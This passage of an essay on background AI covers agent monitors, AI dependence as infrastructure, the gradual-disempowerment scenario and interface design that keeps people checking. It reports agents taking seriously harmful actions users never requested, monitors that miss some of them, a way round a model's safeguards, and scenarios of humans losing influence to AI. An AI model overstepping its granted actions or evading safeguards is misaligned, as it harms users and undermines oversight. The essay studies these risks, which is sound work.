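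Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps because they had different kinds of work, so the monitor may not explain the whole difference.

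Anthropic sells the product in these studies and benefits if people let it run for longer, so independent researchers should repeat the studies. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous. The early version of the monitor caught 83% of real cases of overreach in Anthropic's tests, and the company warned that it was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review where the stakes are high. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review major changes to systems that a business depends on.

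Professional monitoring would also have to work outside programming. Yan tested something closer to a mail agent, with an AI model that approved safe actions and passed doubtful ones to the user. The model flagged all seven actions outside the task, but participants then approved them 46% of the time. This blocked slightly less overreach overall than asking the user about every action. Even a monitor that catches every such action may not help much if the user then approves it. But if the monitor blocks the action itself, it may stop something the user wanted.

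The monitor must also work in the user's interest. If an agent's maker earns a commission on sponsored flights, the maker's monitor may stop the agent from deleting files but still let it book a flight that costs twice as much as another. A bank has a reason to stop fraud because it often bears the loss. An AI company may need a similar incentive, such as legal liability for what its agents do, or checks by an outside auditor with access to the bookings.

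## Dependence on AI that has become infrastructure

A user who no longer reads the replies her email agent sends can still turn the agent off. This would be much harder for a hospital that has relied on AI for notes, bookings and billing for five years. The AI will have become part of the hospital's infrastructure, because the hospital will have changed its staffing, forms and contracts to suit the software.

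### When a system becomes infrastructure

People often describe infrastructure as something nobody notices until it breaks. The idea owes much to *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996), although the paper's account is more complicated. Star and Ruhleder studied software for about 1,400 biologists who worked on the same species of worm. They visited 25 laboratories and talked to more than 100 of the biologists. Most said they liked the software, but most never signed on. Many used the early web instead, though for a few the software became working infrastructure.

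Star and Ruhleder concluded that the same thing can be infrastructure for one person and not for another. A cook uses the water supply without thinking about it, while a plumber works on the pipes. They therefore asked when something is infrastructure, rather than what infrastructure is, and they distrusted the idea of technology sinking into the background because it hides such differences. An AI scribe may be infrastructure for the doctor while the hospital's technical staff work on it every day. If the hospital leaves all of that work to the vendor, it may have no staff of its own who can repair the scribe.

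They also listed eight features of infrastructure. The examples below are invented, but none needs technology that offices lack today.

| Feature | How AI could come to have it |
|---|---|
| It sits inside other systems | A clinic gets an AI scribe as part of its records software |
| It supports each task without anyone setting it up again | A benefits officer opens a file and finds a summary waiting |
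| It reaches beyond one place or event | The same model sorts letters for dozens of councils |
| Newcomers learn it when they join | New officers learn to read the summary and never work from the full file |
| It shapes working habits and they shape it | Doctors say their findings aloud so that the scribe will record them |
| It connects to other systems through standards | Notes arrive in the format that the billing software expects |
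| It builds on what was there before | The model inherits the categories of an old database |
| It becomes visible when it breaks | Claims pile up while the model is offline |

The fourth feature is probably the main reason people forget they depend on AI. Officers who remember the old way of working know what the AI replaced, but once they retire, the remaining staff see the summary as the normal way the office works.

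### Failures that nobody sees

Star and Ruhleder's last feature of infrastructure, that it becomes visible when it breaks, fits AI less well than it fits bridges and power lines. A bad summary or a bad reply from a mail agent doesn't interrupt anyone. Star and Ruhleder thought a backup made people even more aware of the infrastructure that had failed. An AI backup can make the failure harder to notice, because a second model can take over and write text that looks much the same.

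*Now You See It* (2021) also questions how much people learn from breakdowns. It contrasts the view that a technology works because of its original design with the view that it works because people constantly maintain and repair it. On the second view, maintainers already know a good deal about a system while it is working. An organisation that wants to understand its AI could ask them before anything breaks.

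### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) reports that Anthropic suddenly withdrew Fable 5 from everyone because it had no way to verify users' nationality. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way round the model's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws.

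The effects depended on how people used Fable 5. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report, says new sessions in Anthropic's own products moved to the user's default model or to the older Opus 4.8. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error. Requests from other companies' software failed, and Anthropic advised those companies to change models. Their customers could have lost a service without knowing it relied on Fable 5.

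Britain's minister for AI and online safety, Kanishka Narayan, said the pause had affected customers in both countries and raised the issue of technological sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it needs.

Fable 5 returned after 19 days, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. It had a new filter that Anthropic warned might block some legitimate programming tasks. A group called BridgeMind said the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and that the filter kept passing tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified those results. If they are right, some users got back a model that had the same name but behaved noticeably differently.

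Very little has been published about what dependent organisations did in the meantime. IBTimes UK collected reactions mostly from developers and Reddit users, who complained about prices, limits and the new filter. There seem to be no published figures on how many firms changed models, went back to manual work or waited. The episode shows how fast a supplier can withdraw a model from everyone, but it is a poor test of deep dependence because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short a time for a hospital to build its work around it, and Anthropic's other models kept running.

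A shorter interruption followed on 17 July. In *Is Claude's Fable 5 down?*, Banerjee describes a fault in which users couldn't select Fable 5 and were wrongly told they needed usage credits. At the peak, more than 400 people reported it on Down Detector, a website that collects complaints about outages. Such counts leave out people who don't know what has failed, such as someone waiting for a letter that an AI system should have drafted.

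Companies can also restrict access for commercial reasons. Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, reported that Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions a week after its return and charge for each use. A small firm could lose access to a model this way without any technical failure.

### How institutions could stop needing people

In these cases people lost access to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about a future in which the AI keeps working and institutions no longer need the people. Their argument has six steps:

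1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way by deliberate choices, such as voting or boycotting a company, and by being needed as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
3. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI may produce those results more efficiently.
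5. Losses in one system spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

No AI system has to rebel or seek power for this to happen. Each one could do exactly what its owner asked.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so human work and human wants still drive most of the economy. A government that relies on taxes from workers has reason to educate them and listen to them. "Rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue, have less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would come to resemble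 a rentier state. Distributing the money to citizens wouldn't fully solve the problem, because they would depend on the state for income while the state no longer relied on their taxes.

People inside institutions also have influence because they can refuse. Suppose ten officers decide disability claims, and a minister tells them to reject more. The officers can object, apply the rule leniently or talk to a journalist. If AI drafts every decision and two officers sign them, the minister needs only those two to cooperate, and they may not know the cases well enough to object. Claimants then have less protection, even though the law hasn't changed.

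### Which steps depend on people not noticing

Competition drives much of this process, and making the process visible doesn't weaken that pressure. A company may end human review because its rivals have, even if it knows exactly what it is giving up. Countries face the same pressure. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may end up being in the countries whose citizens have the least influence. The argument about taxes doesn't depend on people being unaware either, since people in oil states generally know where the government's money comes from.

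Other parts of the argument do depend on inattention. Kulveit and colleagues say it is hard to appreciate how much people are protected by institutions' need for them, because nobody has seen an economy or a state that didn't need people. Citizens may also not notice that they have less say in their incomes and public services if both are improving.

Background AI would make this worse. The disability office might go from ten decision-makers to two through several software updates and a few retirements, without anyone asking parliament or the claimants whether they agreed. If the office had announced in advance that a machine would decide claims, people could have protested before the change.

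Kulveit and colleagues argue that people wouldn't necessarily notice their own disempowerment and stop it, mainly because economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce each other. So making AI visible would help people respond earlier, but they would still have to agree on limits and enforce them against competitors. Hidden AI could delay that response until people have less power to make one, but it isn't the main cause of disempowerment in this argument.

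### Would people really let this happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios underestimate resistance, because Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down. People interpret new technology, organise and fight over it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes it less likely that the whole world will follow the same course.

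This is a good objection to treating the outcome as settled, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to background AI, which is harder to see than the power looms that threatened textile workers' jobs. Jedlička notes that what the public blames for layoffs can matter more than their real cause. People might therefore fight a well-known chatbot and overlook the software that sorts their benefit claims. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

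*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an informal online critique, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own companies and land, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to coordinate. The critique concludes that the convincing versions of the scenario either require misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what people want, or end with a few people holding most of the power. Its rough guess is that well-aligned AI disempowering all of humanity is about ten times less likely than either.

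A defender could reply that companies and government agencies, rather than individuals, will deploy most AI, and that an AI system that serves a company faithfully may not serve the people in it. But the critique is persuasive about leaders, because Kulveit and colleagues don't explain in much detail how a president with honest, capable advisers would lose power along with everyone else. The disability claimant loses her influence whether or not leaders lose theirs.

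The critique also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, with better knowledge and better AI than they have now. That is reasonable if somebody is measuring the problem, but measuring it could be hard. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether civilisation was still organised around human flourishing before AI arrived. Without an agreed starting point, people will struggle to tell how much influence they have lost to AI.

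### Electricity and its inspectors

Electricity is the most encouraging precedent. Few people think about the current in their walls or the motors that Weiser counted in a car, but societies have built institutions to oversee electricity. As of 2026, only some of these institutions exist for AI.

| Institution for electricity | What it does | Nearest equivalent for AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meter | Records how much each customer uses | Companies count use for billing, but the count doesn't show which decisions depend on AI |
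| Wiring code | Sets rules for safe installation | Binding rules in the EU and China, and a largely voluntary federal approach in the US, as Jedlička describes |
| Inspector | Checks the work and can demand repairs | Regulators assess some medical AI as medical devices, but don't routinely inspect general-purpose AI in offices |
| Circuit breaker | Cuts the current when there is a fault | Some companies run monitors that block their agents' dangerous actions |
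| Backup generator | Keeps a hospital running in a power cut | A second model or trained staff, if the hospital has arranged for them |
| Rules on disconnection | Limit when a utility can cut off a customer | Mostly the terms of the contract |

The lack of a measure of dependence on AI may be the most serious gap. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements that could help, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's role in writing policy. A disability office could likewise publish how many claims an officer decided based on the full file.

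Even with better institutions, AI will still differ from electricity in some ways. An electrician can measure a voltage and compare it with the correct value, but no instrument can give the correct decision on a disputed claim. An inspection of an AI system could also go out of date with the next update, as with scribes.

Electrical codes also exist mainly to prevent fires and shocks, and they don't limit how much a society depends on electricity. A similar code for AI could make each system in the disability office accurate and secure, but the office would still have only two people who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose going beyond safety rules, with mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue to help pay for human work. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping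 the process.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident in familiar methods. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* groups AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it and from the spread of those products through society, and he stresses the big gap between models and products.

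The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a later defence of the essay, explains why the last stage takes time. Companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new AI ability has much economic effect, which gives institutions time to adapt.

Background AI may avoid some of these obstacles. An office that buys a new AI system has to choose it, train staff and change its procedures. If the supplier of its existing software adds AI in an update, the office may do none of this. The slow spread of AI protects institutions less when nobody has to decide to adopt it.

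Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, which means spreading defences through society so that no single failure is disastrous. The Knight Institute's defence contrasts this with restricting who can have powerful AI, which it calls "brittle" because everything depends on one chokepoint. The contrast concerns misuse, but it also applies to dependence. One government order cut off every Fable 5 user, and those who could switch to another model presumably lost the least. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have made clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse risks, and that institutions will have to react quickly to effects nobody can foresee.

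*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't prove AI is like earlier technologies, though it allows that the normal-technology view's policy conclusions may be right for other reasons. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is also gradual, so slow change can't settle the disagreement. Building resilience seems sensible on either view, but an organisation can prepare for losing a system only if it knows it has one.

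### Switching off a system that people have forgotten

A council might learn that its housing software has been putting urgent repairs at the bottom of the list. The software uses AI to rank requests, but the council bought it years ago as a "case management" package. Before the council can pause the AI, it has to find out that the AI is there. The supplier may rent the model from another company, so the council may have to trace the model through two contracts. A list of every AI model the council relies on, including those inside other products, would save days.

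The council then needs to be able to turn off the ranking without losing the tenants' addresses or the repair teams' schedules. If the supplier built everything as one piece, the council must either keep using a faulty system or go without one.

The council also needs an alternative. Another model might rank the repairs, but the council would have to test it on old requests and connect it to the same database. Jedlička describes how sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others make early choices hard to reverse, even when a better technology exists. American railways had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and no line could change to a common gauge without affecting its neighbours. Returning the work to people may be no easier. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to stop investing in human skills as soon as they anticipate automation, so even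 before the AI could judge repair requests well, the council may have stopped training people to do it.

The council could find all this out in advance by switching the AI off for one day a year, much as hospitals test their backup generators. Staff would rank the repairs themselves, see which other services stopped working, and keep some practice at the job. Work would be slower that day and tenants might wait longer, so the council should choose a quiet week and keep the AI ready for emergencies. It is still unclear how well such drills would work for AI, and a single day wouldn't reveal problems that build up over a month.

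Somebody must also have the authority to order the pause and be willing to accept the disruption. Jedlička imagines that people whose jobs depend on AI could become a political bloc that defends it, and even a small supplier will argue for keeping its system on. A private hospital has another reason to hesitate, because it would lose a day's efficiency while its competitors carried on. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every hospital to run the same drill.

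## Designs that stay quiet but can be inspected

A council that wants to pause the AI in its housing software must first find it and see what it has been doing, but staff don't have to watch the rankings every day to do that. Some designers have therefore tried to make systems that normally go unnoticed but that people can examine and correct whenever they choose.

### Seams

Weiser was already looking for something like this in *Building Invisible Interfaces* (1994), a set of slides for a talk. The slides still compare good technology to a pencil that stays out of the way of the writing, but they also list "seamless" as a misleading concept. Weiser thought it was easy to make everything the same and hard to let each thing be itself alongside others. His goal was "seamful systems, with beautiful seams". A seam is a place where parts of a system meet, or where the system reaches a limit.

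The speed of wireless connections kept changing, and Weiser asked how much of this to hide from users. Designers could show the current speed, or let people infer it from how the software behaved. To save batteries, they could colour each button according to the energy it would use, though he wondered whether users would accept this. He also described an eight-foot string that Natalie Jeremijenko had hung from a ceiling and connected to the office network. A motor turned it slightly for each packet of data, so people could hear when the network was busy without looking at a screen.

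In *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, Chalmers and MacColl developed Weiser's remark into a design approach. They point out that a mobile phone shows its signal strength but usually hides when it switches from one network cell to the next. Some phones could display the current cell, and a user with a weak signal might then walk to where the phone would switch to a better cell. Chalmers and MacColl don't claim that showing such seams is always better than hiding them.

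Chalmers and MacColl learned this partly from their own mistake. They had built a system that let a museum visitor with a handheld computer share an exhibition with two people online. Its sensors located the museum visitor to within about half a metre only half the time, but the people online saw that position as an exact point, which sometimes jumped by up to two metres. Chalmers and MacColl decided they had been "excessively seamless" and that showing a blurred area might have been more useful.

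Rogers (2006), in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing*, questioned calm itself as the goal. She compared Weiser's imaginary office worker, Sal, to Victorian aristocrats whose servants were supposed to be invisible. She doubted that computers could predict what people want, and asked whether people would become worse at learning, remembering and thinking if their surroundings did it for them. She wanted "proactive people" instead of proactive computers. In one of her examples, a game called Treasure, players had to move in and out of wireless coverage to collect gold tokens and deposit them, so they had to think about the network's limits. (Rogers also worked with Chalmers on seams, and MacColl, Chalmers and colleagues, in *Seamful ubiquity*, a paper she co-wrote, question whether ubiquitous computing should be seamless.)

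Language models have since become much better at working out what people want, which weakens Rogers's practical objection. The studies of programmers and diabetes patients make her worry about lost abilities harder to dismiss. Few people want chores like paying the electricity bill to be engaging, so her approach suits activities that people value for their own sake or need to stay good at.

*No to NoUI*, a 2013 essay by the designer Timo Arnall on Elasticspace, argues against the slogan that the best interface is no interface, which SAP still repeats. Arnall thinks the slogan hides the cables, data centres and faults of real systems and ignores decades of design thinking. He also argues that words such as "natural" and "intuitive" don't tell designers how to make a complex product easy, and that interfaces are part of culture and not just obstacles. One of his examples is the Nest thermostat,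 which learns a household's habits by itself but has a display that shows when it is learning and a large dial for overruling it. He accepts that people may eventually stop noticing an interface, but thinks it has to be legible first. Wendt, in *Designing for Transparency and the Myth of the Modern Interface*, similarly places interfaces on a spectrum from hidden to conspicuous.

Upol Ehsan and colleagues later applied seams to explainable AI, the field that tries to show people why an AI system gave a particular answer. *PatchLens* (2026) describes their seams as mismatches between what an AI system's designers assumed and the conditions in which people use it. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) compares their approach to a map of home Wi-Fi coverage, which tells people where not to put a desk but doesn't fix the weak spots. It also describes a design study with 43 AI users that found benefits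 in the approach. *Sensible AI* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who sees a predicted diagnosis along with a prompt to look at similar cases with different diagnoses.

In a mail agent, these ideas might lead designers to show different things:

| Source of the idea | What a mail agent might show |
|---|---|
| Weiser | A quiet sign at the edge of the screen that moves faster when the agent sends more mail |
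| Chalmers and MacColl | A separate pile for messages it wasn't sure how to file |
| Rogers | Patterns in the user's mail, so that she can decide what to change |
| Arnall's essay for Elasticspace | What the agent is doing now, and a control for how much it may do alone |
| Ehsan and colleagues | A warning that its maker tested it mainly in English, beside a reply to a French client |

An agent that showed all of this would no longer be quiet. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) recommends revealing what helps people understand a system and concealing what distracts them. *PatchLens* argues, following Inman and Ribes, that no system reveals everything, so designers always have to choose what to reveal and what to leave hidden.

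### Delegate, adjust and check

The Calm Agent framework tries to make that choice for agents. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, start from the fact that a task may run for hours while its user gives it only a few seconds at a time. With a chatbot, she may have to reopen the conversation, read earlier messages to find out where things stand, and describe the change she wants. Jin and colleagues propose three simpler ways to return to a task:

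- Delegate. The user states a goal, or revises it, in her own words.
- Adjust. She uses a control, such as a pause button, that keeps its place and meaning.
- Check. She looks at how the task is going without giving an instruction.

All three use the same stored description of the task:

task = (goal, constraints, state, available actions, history)

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's site meeting. The goal is to find a time that suits everyone, and one constraint is that it can't be on a Friday. The state is "waiting for the builder to reply". The available actions include restoring the old time, and the history lists what the agent has done. The user can change the goal and constraints by delegating, trigger one of the actions by adjusting, and read the state by checking. The agent updates the state and history while the user does something else. If the agent can't establish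 the current state, the display should make that clear.

The prototype, Orvlet, shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. When the agent needs an answer, its question also appears at the edge and stays until the user reads or dismisses it, without taking over the keyboard.

*Calm Agent* is a position paper and reports no user tests. Its examples are also easy tasks, such as playing music, running a countdown and comparing two share prices. A user can hear that the wrong music is playing, but nothing would alert her if an agent had paid the wrong supplier. She would have to decide to check, and many of the diabetes patients had stopped checking.

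Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved when an agent should ask for the user's attention. An agent that asks about everything unclear leaves much of the work to the user, but one that guesses may do something she didn't want. Grouping questions interrupts her less often but may delay an urgent one.

### What the diabetes researchers recommend

Meng and colleagues make three recommendations, all still untested, that partly address this.

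Their first suggestion is to explain more at consequential moments, in layers. An alert would begin with the patient's condition and what to do about it. The patient could then open the trend, the readings behind the alert and the uncertainty of the prediction. These explanations should remain available after years of use, since some patients still questioned their devices long after getting used to them. Showing every detail by default would bring back the work that had tired people out.

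Meng and colleagues also want patients to stay involved. Software can collect readings and do routine calculations, while patients add what it can't detect, such as symptoms, meals or a mistaken assumption. They warn against making patients enter information that changes nothing, because pointless prompts could make them disengage further.

The third recommendation is to design for failed sensors and missed alerts. A device should show whether its sensor is connected, whether its data are complete and whether its alarm is loud enough. It should send urgent warnings in more than one way, such as by sound, vibration and a message to a relative, and it should not suggest that silence means all is well. Such a device might have alerted the woman with the muted alarms, or her sister.

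This last recommendation fills a gap in most designs that people can inspect on demand, which rely on the user to suspect a problem. For example, a mail agent that has lost access to an account could display a warning instead of an empty list. The recommendation wouldn't help when the agent is connected but gives a wrong result with high confidence, so designers may have to make people stop and think in those cases.

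### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which delay an AI's advice or show it only on request, with 199 people in the United States. The participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap but misidentified the ingredient to replace a quarter of the time. With two ordinary designs, people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

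When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, those figures were 48% and 27%. People without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing people to think recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

Across all the questions, people did about equally well with both kinds of design, and better than without AI. Forcing helped them when the AI was wrong, but they probably lost some of that gain by doing slightly worse when it was right. Forcing is therefore most useful where following a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

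People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. With these designs, fully correct swaps after bad advice rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, a rise that could easily be chance.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that came closer to the way agents work. In it, 214 people used an AI system that wrote a plan and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered a question about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental effort. Doing both may have been no better, or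 even worse.

Participants still thought the what-if question was more helpful. A company that chooses between designs by asking customers which they like may well drop the one that protects them best.

Designs that force people to think don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. An agent that requests approval for a payment should therefore show the invoice and the order side by side, so that its user can compare them in seconds.

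What the friction makes people do probably matters too. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists many designs that researchers have tried. One makes people hold the send button longer if their request is short, which encourages them to write more but doesn't direct them to any mistake. Another stops programmers from using AI-written code until they explain parts of it, which at least makes them practise a skill they need for checking it.

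Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study spent about 15 minutes on the task, so the results don't show what happens after months. An agent that often asks questions meant to make people think may also cause approval fatigue, which is a reason to save such questions for a few actions.

### Newsletters, replies, meetings and invoices

Suppose a self-employed architect has an assistant that files newsletters, drafts replies, moves meetings and pays invoices. Four questions can help to decide what she should see:

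1. How much harm would a mistake do? This determines how much of her attention the action deserves.
2. Can she undo it? If not, she needs to see the action before it happens.
3. Would the mistake show itself? If not, the assistant has to report the action without waiting for her to check.
4. Who else does it affect? Those people may need to see something as well.

| Action | Harm from a mistake | Can she undo it? | Would it show itself? | Who else it affects | What she should see |
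|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing newsletters | Usually small | Yes | No, because she doesn't see the message | Usually nobody | Nothing at the time, then a weekly list of newly filed senders |
| Drafting replies | None until she sends one, then possibly a lost client | Only before sending | Perhaps only when a client complains | The recipient | The draft, with prices, dates and promises highlighted |
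| Moving meetings | Moderate | Partly, since others may have changed their plans | Usually, but perhaps too late | Everyone invited | A quiet notice for her own appointments, a question first for meetings with clients |
| Paying invoices | Large | Often not | Perhaps only when the real supplier asks for its money | The supplier | A question before any unusual payment, and a list of routine ones |

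A rough calculation shows why she shouldn't have to approve everything. Asking her is worthwhile if:

error rate × share of errors she would catch × cost of an error > cost of answering

If one invoice in 500 is wrong, a wrong payment costs her £2,000 and she would catch 80% of the errors, asking her to check each invoice saves her £3.20 on average. If her time is worth £60 an hour and she takes half a minute to answer, each check costs her 50p. For newsletters, one in 100 might end up in the wrong place, at a cost of £5. At the same catch rate, asking would save her only 4p per newsletter, but even ten seconds of her time is worth 17p.

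These numbers are invented, but they show how much the value of asking depends on whether she reads the requests. If she caught only 13.6% of wrong invoices, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, asking would save about 54p and hardly be worth the interruption.

The assistant can help her stay alert by asking less often. It could pay the usual phone bill to the usual account and ask only about new suppliers, changed bank details and unexpected amounts. For a large payment, it could ask what she expected to pay before showing her the figure. Some participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment similarly had to choose before they saw the advice. This might help her notice an inflated bill, but the experiment was about meals, so it is only indirect evidence.

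The formula includes only the architect's own losses, so she still needs the fourth question. Moving a meeting might save her an hour but cost her client a morning's pay. The client should be able to see that an assistant proposed the change and to refuse it, even if the architect would rather not be disturbed.

### Where the rule is hard to apply

The table sorts actions by type, but harm often depends on the details. For example, the assistant might quietly file a final notice from the planning department because it looks like a newsletter. It could leave any message from a new sender in the inbox and show the architect a few randomly chosen filed messages each week, but she could still miss the notice's deadline.

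Some systems defeat their own purpose if they report what they do. *Explainability Challenges in Continuous Invisible AI for Self-Augmentation* (Talypova and Wintersberger, 2023) gives the example of software that holds back notifications while its user is concentrating. If it sends her an explanation every time it delays a message, it interrupts her anyway. It could list the delayed messages at lunchtime, but by then an urgent one may be three hours old. She could name a few people who always get through, but the software would still hold back a stranger's call about an emergency.

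Talypova and Wintersberger also point out that when a system works continuously, its effects build up gradually and no single decision stands out. The architect's assistant might move the same junior colleague's meetings eleven times in two months. Each change is small and easy to reverse, so it appears only as a quiet notice, but the colleague may conclude that the architect doesn't value his time. She would need a summary of patterns to notice the repeated changes, and somebody would have to decide in advance which patterns to look for.

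The right setting also differs between people. A mistaken £40 payment that is a nuisance to the architect could leave a pensioner without money for food. An assistant might try to learn such differences from behaviour, but Jin and colleagues warn that someone who ignores a notification doesn't necessarily want fewer. She may have been busy, or she may have stopped paying attention, in which case a quieter assistant would make things worse.

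Yan's experiment with rules set in advance suggests that letting users choose every setting isn't a complete solution either. Most users will probably keep the defaults, and a company that wants its assistant to seem effortless has a reason to make those defaults quiet. A regulator could require the assistant to ask the user before certain actions, such as a first payment to a new account, whatever the user or the company prefers.

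The four questions don't account for how people develop skills. A routine reply is low in stakes, and the architect can correct it before it goes out, so the rule lets the assistant draft every one. But a trainee in her office would learn how to deal with clients by writing these replies. The architect might have the trainee write the first draft and let the assistant comment on it, though this would take longer.
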